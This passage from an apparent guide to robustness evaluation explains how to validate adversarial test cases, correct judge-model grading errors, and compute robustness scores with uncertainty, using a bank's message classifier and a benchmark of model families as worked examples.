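People checked a small sample of financial news sentences that had fooled the classifier and passed the filters. The original label was still correct for only 59% of those from the adversarially trained paraphrasing model, compared with 50% of those from a word-swapping program. Before adversarial training, the paraphrasing model kept the label every time but fooled the classifier far less often. The training rewarded it for passing the filters and fooling the classifier at the same time, which favours sentences that exploit gaps in the filters. Filters are therefore useful for rejecting bad cases,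 but passing them is weak evidence that an adversarial case is valid.

A general-purpose language model can also miss errors. In an audit for *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician found factual errors in six of 60 items from a synthetic medical dataset. Two language models reviewed the same items, and each found only three of the six.

### Removing near duplicates

Near duplicates may all be valid, but they count the same weakness several times. After removing exact copies, a program can score each remaining pair of messages by how many words they share:

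overlap = number of different words in both messages / number of different words in either message

"Someone has used my card" and "Someone used my card" share four of five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.8. The bank could send every pair that scores at least 0.8 to a reviewer. It shouldn't delete them automatically, because messages with opposite meanings can also score that high. For example, if two messages each have 20 distinct words and differ only in "did" and "didn't", they share 19 of 21 words, an overlap of 0.90.

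When the bank removes near-duplicates, it compares each variant only with other variants of the same kind, because a letter swap and a synonym swap of the same message are supposed to be nearly identical, and removing one would leave that message's set of variants incomplete. The bank also compares the variants with the training messages, since the classifier may have memorised the answer to a near copy.

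### Asking people without showing them the label

The most direct way to check a label is to test whether people who haven't seen it give the same answer. At the bank, two staff members independently read each variant and choose a department. They don't see the original message, the label or the classifier's answer, because any of these could influence them.

People checking altered messages should also see unaltered ones, because people disagree with some labels on ordinary text too. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about short reviews that nine word-swapping programs had altered to fool a sentiment classifier. Each person first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, and never two versions of the same review. Participants gave the intended label to 88.78% of the originals but 71.86% of the altered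 reviews. The figure was 55.4% for two of the programs, barely better than guessing, while for four others it did not differ significantly from the figure for the originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. But their participants also disagreed with the label on 11.22% of the original reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

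The survey also casts doubt on two automatic checks. Changing more words had no measurable effect on whether a review kept its label, so limiting the number of changed words doesn't ensure validity. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while participants who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvGLUE, a benchmark built by applying many attack methods to standard language tasks. The paper is often cited for its more alarming claim that around 90% of automatically generated adversarial examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators too, but its own breakdown doesn't support this. On the sentiment task, out of every 100 word-swapped texts that fooled one model, about 62 were dropped because they didn't fool two other models, and another 16 because too many words had changed. Neither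 reason shows that a text was invalid. Only about 22 reached the annotators, who rejected 12.

Across the five tasks, annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-swapped texts they saw, but the rule for keeping a text was strict. At least four of five annotators had to agree on an answer that matched the original label. On the inference task MNLI, the annotators got 80.4% of ordinary items right, so if their mistakes were independent, about a quarter of unaltered items would have failed the same rule.

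### Are cases written by language models better?

The programs in those two studies mostly swapped words or rearranged sentences, and testers can now ask a language model for a fluent rewrite. Audits from 2026 found far fewer bad cases in model-written material, although the share varies:

- Jia and colleagues had two people rate 160 of the agent scenarios that GPT-5.4 wrote for them. Of the 320 ratings, 307 were passes.
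- In *BenchBench* (2026), two raters checked 146 test items written by language models. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of them.
- In *X-Coder* (2026), an audit of 150 synthetic programming tasks found that 12.7% had an incorrect reference solution.

Writing cases by hand doesn't necessarily make them more valid. For *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a set of Korean speech benchmarks, annotators audited 120 questions from KMMAU. They judged 90.0% of the questions written by a language model to be answerable, 89.7% of those written by people, and 100% of those generated by fixed rules from information about the speakers.

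These rates are probably too optimistic for adversarial tests. Several of the audits followed automatic filtering, and none checked only cases that had fooled a model, the kind Kelly and colleagues kept for *Humanity's First Exam*.

High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading when flaws are rare. The two *BenchBench* raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, but mostly because both passed nearly everything. Judging by the figures, only one of the five flawed items was flagged by both. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.32. The bank therefore rechecks any variant that either reviewer rejects.

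### Settling disputed items

A test question can be sound even when models dispute its official answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity questions that first flagged those where models tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions against authoritative sources. It found the official answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. Two people reviewed 50 of its verdicts and confirmed 46. Deleting every flagged question would have removed mostly sound ones, which would also have been among the hardest because many models got them wrong.

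People with the relevant expertise should therefore make the final decision. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) follows this approach for a set of medical calculations. An auditing agent flagged 279 of 1,047 test items as likely errors, and physicians then reviewed disputed cases. Some questions were impossible to answer. The researchers suggest keeping these but relabeling them so that a model gets credit for declining to answer.

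Sometimes the label is right but the grading software parses the answer incorrectly. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, a researcher rechecked 420 items with the automatic scores hidden. In the one set checked in full, all 35 disagreements came from parsing errors.

Looking for a common cause of errors also helps. In the *X-Coder* audit, 94% of the wrong test labels came from a single fault that left the expected output blank, which a simple filter could catch. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in well-known datasets reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants. At the bank, a wrong label on one original would spoil all five messages in its family, so reviewers check the 200 originals first.

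If the two reviewers at the bank disagree about a variant, a third person who knows the routing rules decides and records the reason. Messages that could reasonably go to either of two departments are rejected, and the testers generate replacements.

Finally, the testers should audit a random sample of the accepted cases. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, sampled 150 released items without looking at how models had answered them. Both annotators passed 149 of the 150. But they assumed the source facts were correct, so the audit would have missed an item built on a false fact.

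### A human baseline on the final test

Even valid variants may be harder than the originals for people too. To find out, the bank can ask staff who took no part in the review to sort the final 200 originals and 800 variants. Five people could each sort one message from every family, so that nobody sees two versions of the same message. If they do equally well on originals and variants, greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the classifier's drop from 95% to 85%. If their accuracy also falls by about ten points, the drop is much weaker evidence of a problem specific to the classifier.

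The people who selected the test cases can't also provide the human baseline. Wang and colleagues report average human accuracies of 85% to 92% on the AdvGLUE tasks. They calculated these by comparing the answer of one of the five annotators who had selected the items with the majority answer of all five. They kept an item only if at least four annotators agreed, so the expected score was at least 80% even if other readers would have found the items confusing.

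### When a judge model does the grading

Grading is easy for the bank because a program can compare the chosen department with the label. A program can't check whether a chatbot's reply is harmful by making such a comparison, so testers often use a judge model. A judge that was accurate in earlier checks may still be inaccurate on the replies that an adversarial test produces.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures this problem using replies from four language models under attack. Researchers and paid labellers rated from 1 to 5 how far each reply complied with a harmful request, and counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The abstract gives 6,642 labelled replies and the introduction 6,442. The larger number is correct, because the researchers labelled 2,370 and the paid labellers 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages. People rated 1,437 replies harmful, which is 22% of the total,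 but the paper prints 78%.

Four other judge models then graded these replies and did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 57% according to one passage and 53% according to another. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful wouldn't have helped much, because in one set of results the probability that a judge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

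The result is narrower than the title suggests, because people labelled only replies that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are common and easy to grade. The earlier judge had misgraded the harmless replies that remained, so they were probably difficult for the other judges too. Accuracy across all replies would almost certainly be higher. The study also can't show how many harmful replies the earlier judge missed.

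There is good evidence that false alarms inflate attack success rates. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies it produces, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies.

To correct for replies that the judge wrongly flagged as harmful, the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. They also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Multiplying by precision can only lower a success rate, so it can't account for harmful replies that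 the judge missed.

How often a judge agrees with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other. Jia and colleagues had pairs of annotators label 160 agent conversations as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdict. The annotators agreed with each other 80.0% of the time and with the judge 78.1% of the time. Where both annotators agreed, the judge matched them in 85.2% of cases, so some of its apparent errors were probably borderline cases.

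### Correcting for a judge's errors

Testers can estimate the true failure rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let d be the share of real failures that the judge detects, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. If π is the true failure rate, the judge will on average report:

observed rate = d · π + f · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

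Suppose a judge flags 160 of a chatbot's 800 replies, or 20%. It detects 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable replies. The corrected failure rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5%, or 100 replies. The judge would detect 90 of those 100 failures and wrongly flag 70 of the 700 acceptable replies, which adds up to the 160 flags. The correction estimates the total number of failures but doesn't show which 70 flags are wrong.

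This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent form. Testers need both error rates to use it, so a rank correlation like the one reported for Bloom's judge isn't enough.

The formula also works when the graders are people. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants disagreed with the label on 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the originals. If participants misjudged positive and negative reviews at the same rate, and altered reviews no more often than originals, then about 22% of the altered reviews had actually changed sentiment, from (0.2814 − 0.1122) / (0.8878 − 0.1122). The true share may be lower, because participants found the altered reviews less clear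 and probably made more mistakes on them.

### How precise is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because d and f are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. Suppose people measured d on m₁ real failures and f on m₀ acceptable replies, and the judge graded n replies. With p as the observed rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

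[ p(1 − p)/n + π² · d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − π)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (d − f)²

In the chatbot example, if people graded 100 replies of each kind, the 95% interval around 12.5% would run from about 5% to 20%. About three quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of f, so extra human grading would help most on acceptable replies.

If people graded 200 randomly chosen replies from the chatbot, the interval would be only about 8% to 17%, so the judge adds cost here without adding precision. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with these error rates, even one that grades an unlimited number of replies, can beat the same amount of human grading only if the true failure rate is between roughly 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading, though one judge was on another benchmark.

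### When the correction makes things worse

The correction is unreliable when d and f are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any error. Even with a fairly good judge, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If the judge in the example really flags 15% of acceptable replies instead of 10%, the corrected failure rate falls from 12.5% to 6.7%.

Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct another model's scores is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a gap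 between d and f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

Separate error rates for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such a case instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

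Testers may also have to assume that a grader's error rates are the same on material where they haven't measured them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments on scientific papers to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for such comparisons, an assumption they describe as plausible but untested.

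If a judge reports no failures and never raises a false alarm, the formula gives a true failure rate of zero whether the judge detects 90% of failures or 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, points out that without independent human labels, a 0% rate from a judge puts no limit on the true rate. People therefore need to grade some of the replies that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged.

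## Computing robustness scores and their uncertainty

The bank now has a checked result for each of its 200 original messages and 800 variants. The classifier got 190 originals and 680 variants right. Counted family by family, its errors look like this:

| Wrong variants in the family | Families | Wrong originals | Wrong variants in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 30 | 0 | 30 |
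| Two | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Three | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All families | 200 | 10 | 120 |

With the same totals, anywhere from 35% to 85% of families could have come through without an error. The actual figure is 65%.

### Five scores from one run

| Metric | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | How many more messages in 100 does the classifier get wrong after a change? | 95% − 85% | 10 points |
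| Accuracy ratio | How much of its accuracy does it keep? | 85% / 95% | 0.89 |
| Error rate on variants of correctly answered originals | How often does a single change break a right answer? | 90 / 760 | 11.8% |
| Robust accuracy | How many messages does it get right in every version tried? | 130 / 200 | 65% |
| Attack success rate | How many right answers can at least one of the four changes break? | 60 / 190 | 31.6% |

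The 760 in the third row is the number of variants made from the 190 correctly answered originals. The 90 errors among them are in the families with one or two wrong variants.

This one run produces five accurate results. The bank could announce that its classifier keeps 89% of its accuracy, or that a change turns a right answer wrong only 11.8% of the time. A critic could say that accuracy fell by 10 points, that only 65% of messages are still classified correctly after every change, or that attacks succeed on 31.6% of them.

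The classifier misclassified 90 variants whose originals it got right and correctly classified 10 whose originals it got wrong, a net drop of 80 out of 800, or 10 points. The ratio, which Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, also depends on the starting accuracy. A fall from 50% to 40% is 10 points too, but its ratio is only 0.80.

The attack success rate leaves out the ten wrong originals because an attacker can't break an answer that is already wrong. If the bank counted every family with an error, the figure would be 70 of 200, or 35%. The usual definition links the two worst-case scores:

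robust accuracy = accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.95 × (1 − 0.316) = 0.65

Agreement, the share of families in which all five answers match, also happens to be 65%. In each family where the classifier got the original wrong, it got one variant right, so its answers differed.

### More attempts give a higher attack success rate

The bank tried four changes on each message. It can work out what it would have found with fewer changes by averaging the results over every possible subset of that size. In a family with two wrong variants, for example, only one of the six possible pairs misses both errors.

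| Variants tried per message | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 65.0% |

The classifier and its answers are the same in every row. If its errors had been independent, with an 11.8% risk for every variant, four attempts would have produced at least one error for 39.6% of the inputs it had classified correctly. The actual rate is lower because the errors are concentrated in some families.

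Some robustness scores take the worst result over several kinds of change. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) studies one such score, from the mathematics competition that Štefánik and colleagues describe. The competition labels a model's answer to a problem as robust or spurious based on the largest drop in accuracy over seven kinds of rewrite. A drop of up to 10 points means robust, and one of 25 points or more means spurious. In a small sample of olympiad problems, one kind of rewrite, which adds a contradictory premise, most often decided the label, so the label mostly reflects whether a model notices a contradiction. When each drop is measured from only a few attempts, the largest measured drop also tends to be bigger than the largest real one.

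### How precise is the 85%?

With 200 different messages, the bank would have got a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of such differences. For a share p of n independent answers:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.85 × 0.15 / 800 ) = 0.0126

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.5 points. But the 800 variants aren't independent. If the classifier misclassifies one variant of a message, it is more likely to misclassify another, so four variants of one message carry less information than four unrelated messages.

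Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistics guide from Anthropic, recommends clustered standard errors for related questions. In the bank's case, each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0. The bank adds up how far a family's four scores lie from the average of 0.85, squares that sum, and does the same for every family:

SE = (1/n) × √( total over all families of (sum of deviations in the family)² )

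In a family with no wrong variants, the deviations add up to 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. With one, two or three wrong variants, they add up to −0.4, −1.4 or −2.4. The total of the squares is:

130 × 0.36 + 30 × 0.16 + 30 × 1.96 + 10 × 5.76 = 168

The standard error is √168 / 800 = 0.0162, so the margin is 3.2 points instead of 2.5. The 800 variants are therefore about as informative as 490 unrelated messages.

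The difference between clustered and ordinary standard errors can be much larger. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model on MGSM was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, it was three times the ordinary one.

For a score with no simple formula, the bank can use a bootstrap. It draws 200 families at random from its own 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score varies. The bank must draw whole families, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. The margins are about 0.03 for the ratio and 2.7 points for the 11.8% error rate. The margins for robust accuracy and the attack success rate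 are wider, about 6.6 points, because each family contributes only one yes or no to those scores.

These methods can fail on small samples. *Position* (2025) found that both the 1.96 rule and the bootstrap gave unreliable intervals when language models were evaluated on fewer than a few hundred items. Suppose a classifier got all 40 of the bank's original fraud reports right. Both methods would give a margin of zero, even though the classifier could still fail on other reports. The Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, would run from 91% to 100%.

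All these margins of error cover only the random variation in which messages the bank sampled. They don't account for invalid variants or for damaging changes that nobody tried.

### Comparing scores on the same messages

The bank measured both accuracies on the same families, so it should use a paired analysis to calculate the margin on the 10-point drop. This analysis takes one difference per family, the original's score minus the average score of its variants. The difference is 0 in 130 families, 0.25 in 30, 0.5 in 30 and −0.25 in the ten with a wrong original. The average is 0.10, with a margin of 2.8 points. The margin would be 4.4 points if the bank treated the accuracies as coming from separate sets of messages. Pairing reduces it because a message that is hard in every version no longer adds noise.

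The same method works for two models that take the same test:

SE² of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

Here r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual items. It is usually positive because models tend to do badly on the same items. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a third, but his formula gives a half. If the items come in families, the bank should take differences first and then group them by family.

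### Mixed models

A mixed model, which is a statistical model and not an AI system, can handle several comparisons at once. The simplest version for the bank is:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = a + b × v + u

P is the probability of a right answer, and v is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The number u is the family's difficulty, which the model treats as a random draw, and b is the effect of changing a message. The bank could replace b with a separate effect for each kind of change, or add a term for each classifier. The method also works when a family is missing a variant. Długosz and colleagues used a model of this form to re-examine GSM-Symbolic.

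Keller and colleagues favour such models partly because the models also estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source. The UK's AI Security Institute offers HiBayES, a Bayesian version for data with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions within subject areas.

Mixed models are easy to set up wrongly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, first included a term for each question's subject but not for the question itself. Adding the missing term reduced the standard error of a difference between models from 0.0157 to 0.0130. In another attempt, the software estimated no clustering in data that had some. The bank should therefore check a mixed model's margins against those from the simpler family calculation.

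### The more comparisons, the more false alarms

The bank may also want to know which of its four changes does the most damage. Comparing every pair takes six tests, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm.

Mandujano Reyes simulated this with four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six tests showed a difference in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.8% here. With it, only 4% of simulations had a false alarm. Holm's method is less strict but still controls false alarms. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by six, the next smallest with 5% divided by five, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

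Correction also changed the results on real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six small, older models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. In a mixed model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so a ranking that depends on that difference is not secure.

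### Accuracy against the strength of a change

All the bank's letter-swap variants contain a single swap, so its score can't show what two or three swaps would do. A strength curve plots accuracy against the size of the change. For worst-case tests, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends drawing the whole curve instead of reporting robust accuracy at one limit:

robust accuracy at limit ε = share of items the model gets right under every change of size ε or less

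A tester can draw this curve from one number per item, the size of the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose a model gets five unaltered items right, and the smallest changes that cause errors are one, two, two and four letter swaps for the first four items, with none found for the fifth. Robust accuracy is then 100% with no swaps, 80% with up to one, 40% with up to two or three, and 20% with up to four. The curve never rises, because a higher limit still allows all the smaller changes. Like any score from a search, the measured curve is an upper bound.

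Curves matter most when they cross, because the ranking then depends on the chosen limit. For example, classifier A might get 90% right at one swap and 60% at three, while classifier B gets 85% and 75%. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that rankings of image classifiers can depend heavily on this limit and on how the tester measures distance. Drawing the full curve for a large model takes a lot of computing, however, because the tester must run a strong search on every item.

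Average-case curves show accuracy at each level of perturbation strength separately, so they can rise as well as fall. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used them to test four older models on 4,473 altered versions of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. The versions covered seven kinds of change, each with five levels. For most kinds, Golsefid set a version's level by measuring how much the text had changed, not by the level requested from the generator.

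Golsefid summarises each curve by its collapse point, the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on unaltered questions. For the bank's classifier, the threshold would be 0.8 × 95% = 76%. All four models collapsed when the question came with conflicting instructions, but GPT-4o mini also collapsed on added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. The collapse point is uncertain when accuracy is close to the threshold, because with an average of 128 tests for each kind and level of alteration, the margin of error on each accuracy score is about seven percentage points.

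Another of Golsefid's scores, stability, gives more weight to larger changes:

stability = sum of (correctness × size of change) / sum of (size of change)

If a model is right after a change to 10% of the text and wrong after a change to 40%, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. Stability weights each result by the share of characters changed, so a long, harmless addition counts for more than a deleted "not".

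### Repeated attempts and pass^k

The bank's classifier always gives the same answer to the same message, so running it again would add nothing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may solve a task on one attempt but not the next. For a given task, the score pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. A programmer who can check each attempt and keep the best one cares about pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time.

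If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. Suppose a model succeeds on five of six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power instead gives (5/6)⁴ = 48%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method gives too high a figure on average because it can count the same success more than once.

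Testers must calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Its true pass^4 is 0.75 × 0.2⁴ + 0.25 × 0.8⁴ = 10.4%. Raising the average to the fourth power would give 1.5%.

The choice of score can change the conclusion. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on five sets of business tasks. The training raised single-attempt success by 4 to 15 points, depending on the set, but overall pass@5 did not change significantly and pass@20 was almost the same. This fits their view that the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

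Repeating the same tasks doesn't make up for having few of them. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is:

variance = ( variance of success rates between tasks + average of ρ(1 − ρ) / N ) / M

Here ρ is the model's true success rate on a task. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025. Miller calculates that if success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a second attempt per task cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts cut it by only two thirds.

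Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can turn varied success rates into all-or-nothing results that differ even more between tasks.

### *Humanity's First Exam*

Kelly (2026) announced this benchmark on 24 November 2026 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Kelly and colleagues wrote short original prompts that test basic skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Each prompt had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

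They then wrote four variants of each original, changing details such as names, order or layout. The right answer could change but the skill could not. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This gave 315 complete families, which they filtered as follows:

| Step | Families left | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete families of five | 315 | 1,575 |
| Keep a family if at least three of four people solved the original | 251 | 1,255 |
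| Remove families with serious flaws | 136 | 680 |
| Drop one variant from each family | 136 | 544 |

The audit removed 115 of 251 families, nearly half, for flaws such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

Four people attempted each of the 315 originals without tools. They were right 80.3% of the time overall and 90.8% on the 136 originals in the final test. The 90.8% is probably too high, because the same answers determined which families stayed in the test. People attempted only the originals, and each person tried a prompt once, so there is no human score for a whole family.

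Each of the 18 models attempted every prompt six times, also without tools. The main score is:

family pass^4 = product of the pass^4 scores of the family's four prompts

A family's score estimates the chance that a model would answer correctly in all of 16 attempts, four at each of the family's four prompts. A single mistake in the 24 recorded attempts, six per prompt, lowers the score from 100% to 33%. If the model gets any prompt right three times or fewer, the family scores zero.

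The last column below shows single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power, which is the expected score if errors were independent and equally likely on every attempt.

| Model | Single try | All four tries at one prompt | All 16 tries in a family | All 16 if errors were even and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
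| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 91.8% | 76.4% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 88.4% | 68.9% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 25% |
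| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 75.8% | 44.7% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The margins of error on the family scores range from about 4 to 8 points, so the order of neighbouring models is often uncertain, but larger differences are clear. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind over a whole family.

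About 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to fix these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

### Why 97.8% becomes 92.4% and not 70%

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it fails repeatedly. It got 97.8% of prompts right on a single try, 97.9% on at least one of four tries, and 97.5% on all four. If every try had carried an independent 2.2% risk of failure, the model would have solved nearly every prompt at least once in four tries, but only 91.5% of them all four times. The actual figures are close together because the model nearly always gets the same result when it retries a prompt. They are consistent with it failing about 11 of the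 544 prompts on every try and almost never failing the rest.

Repetition therefore lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost nothing, and most of the loss comes from requiring it to solve four different prompts. If failures on the four prompts were independent, its family score would be about 0.975⁴, or 90.4%. The actual score is two points higher because some of the failed prompts belong to the same family, so fewer families contain a failure.

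The general rule is that uneven success rates raise the chance of a perfect run:

average of pᵏ ≥ (average of p)ᵏ

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives this for attempts that share a hidden condition, and recommends investigating any large gap between the two sides before treating attempts as independent. The same unevenness makes retries less useful. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were even and independent, four tries would almost always produce at least one right answer, but in practice they improve on one try by 0.1 points. Pan and colleagues warn that in teams of AI agents, copies of one model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong reliability for the team.

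Most of the other models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model never solved, and the rest from prompts that it solved on only some tries.

### Selected prompts and a demanding score

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that models had failed, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% doesn't estimate how well it handles everyday requests. The effect of this selection on the ranking is harder to judge. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the selection didn't penalize them directly. But many are successors of the models used for selection and may share their weaknesses.

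Requiring 16 successes also lowers any score below 100%. A model with the same independent 99% chance of success on each try would get a family score of 85%, close to the average of the top five models here. A person with a 90.8% chance on each try would score only 21%. Human errors may also be uneven, so the real human score could be higher, but the benchmark offers no evidence that people would beat the leading models on this measure.

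Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because nearly all of them solve at least one of 16 attempts in every family. This is a weak test of capability, since a model with a 30% chance on each attempt would pass it 99.7% of the time. It also credits a model with a whole family for solving one prompt, even if the model never solves another prompt in that family. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the prompt-level results suggest that most of the remaining failures are on prompts it can't solve, at least under these test conditions.

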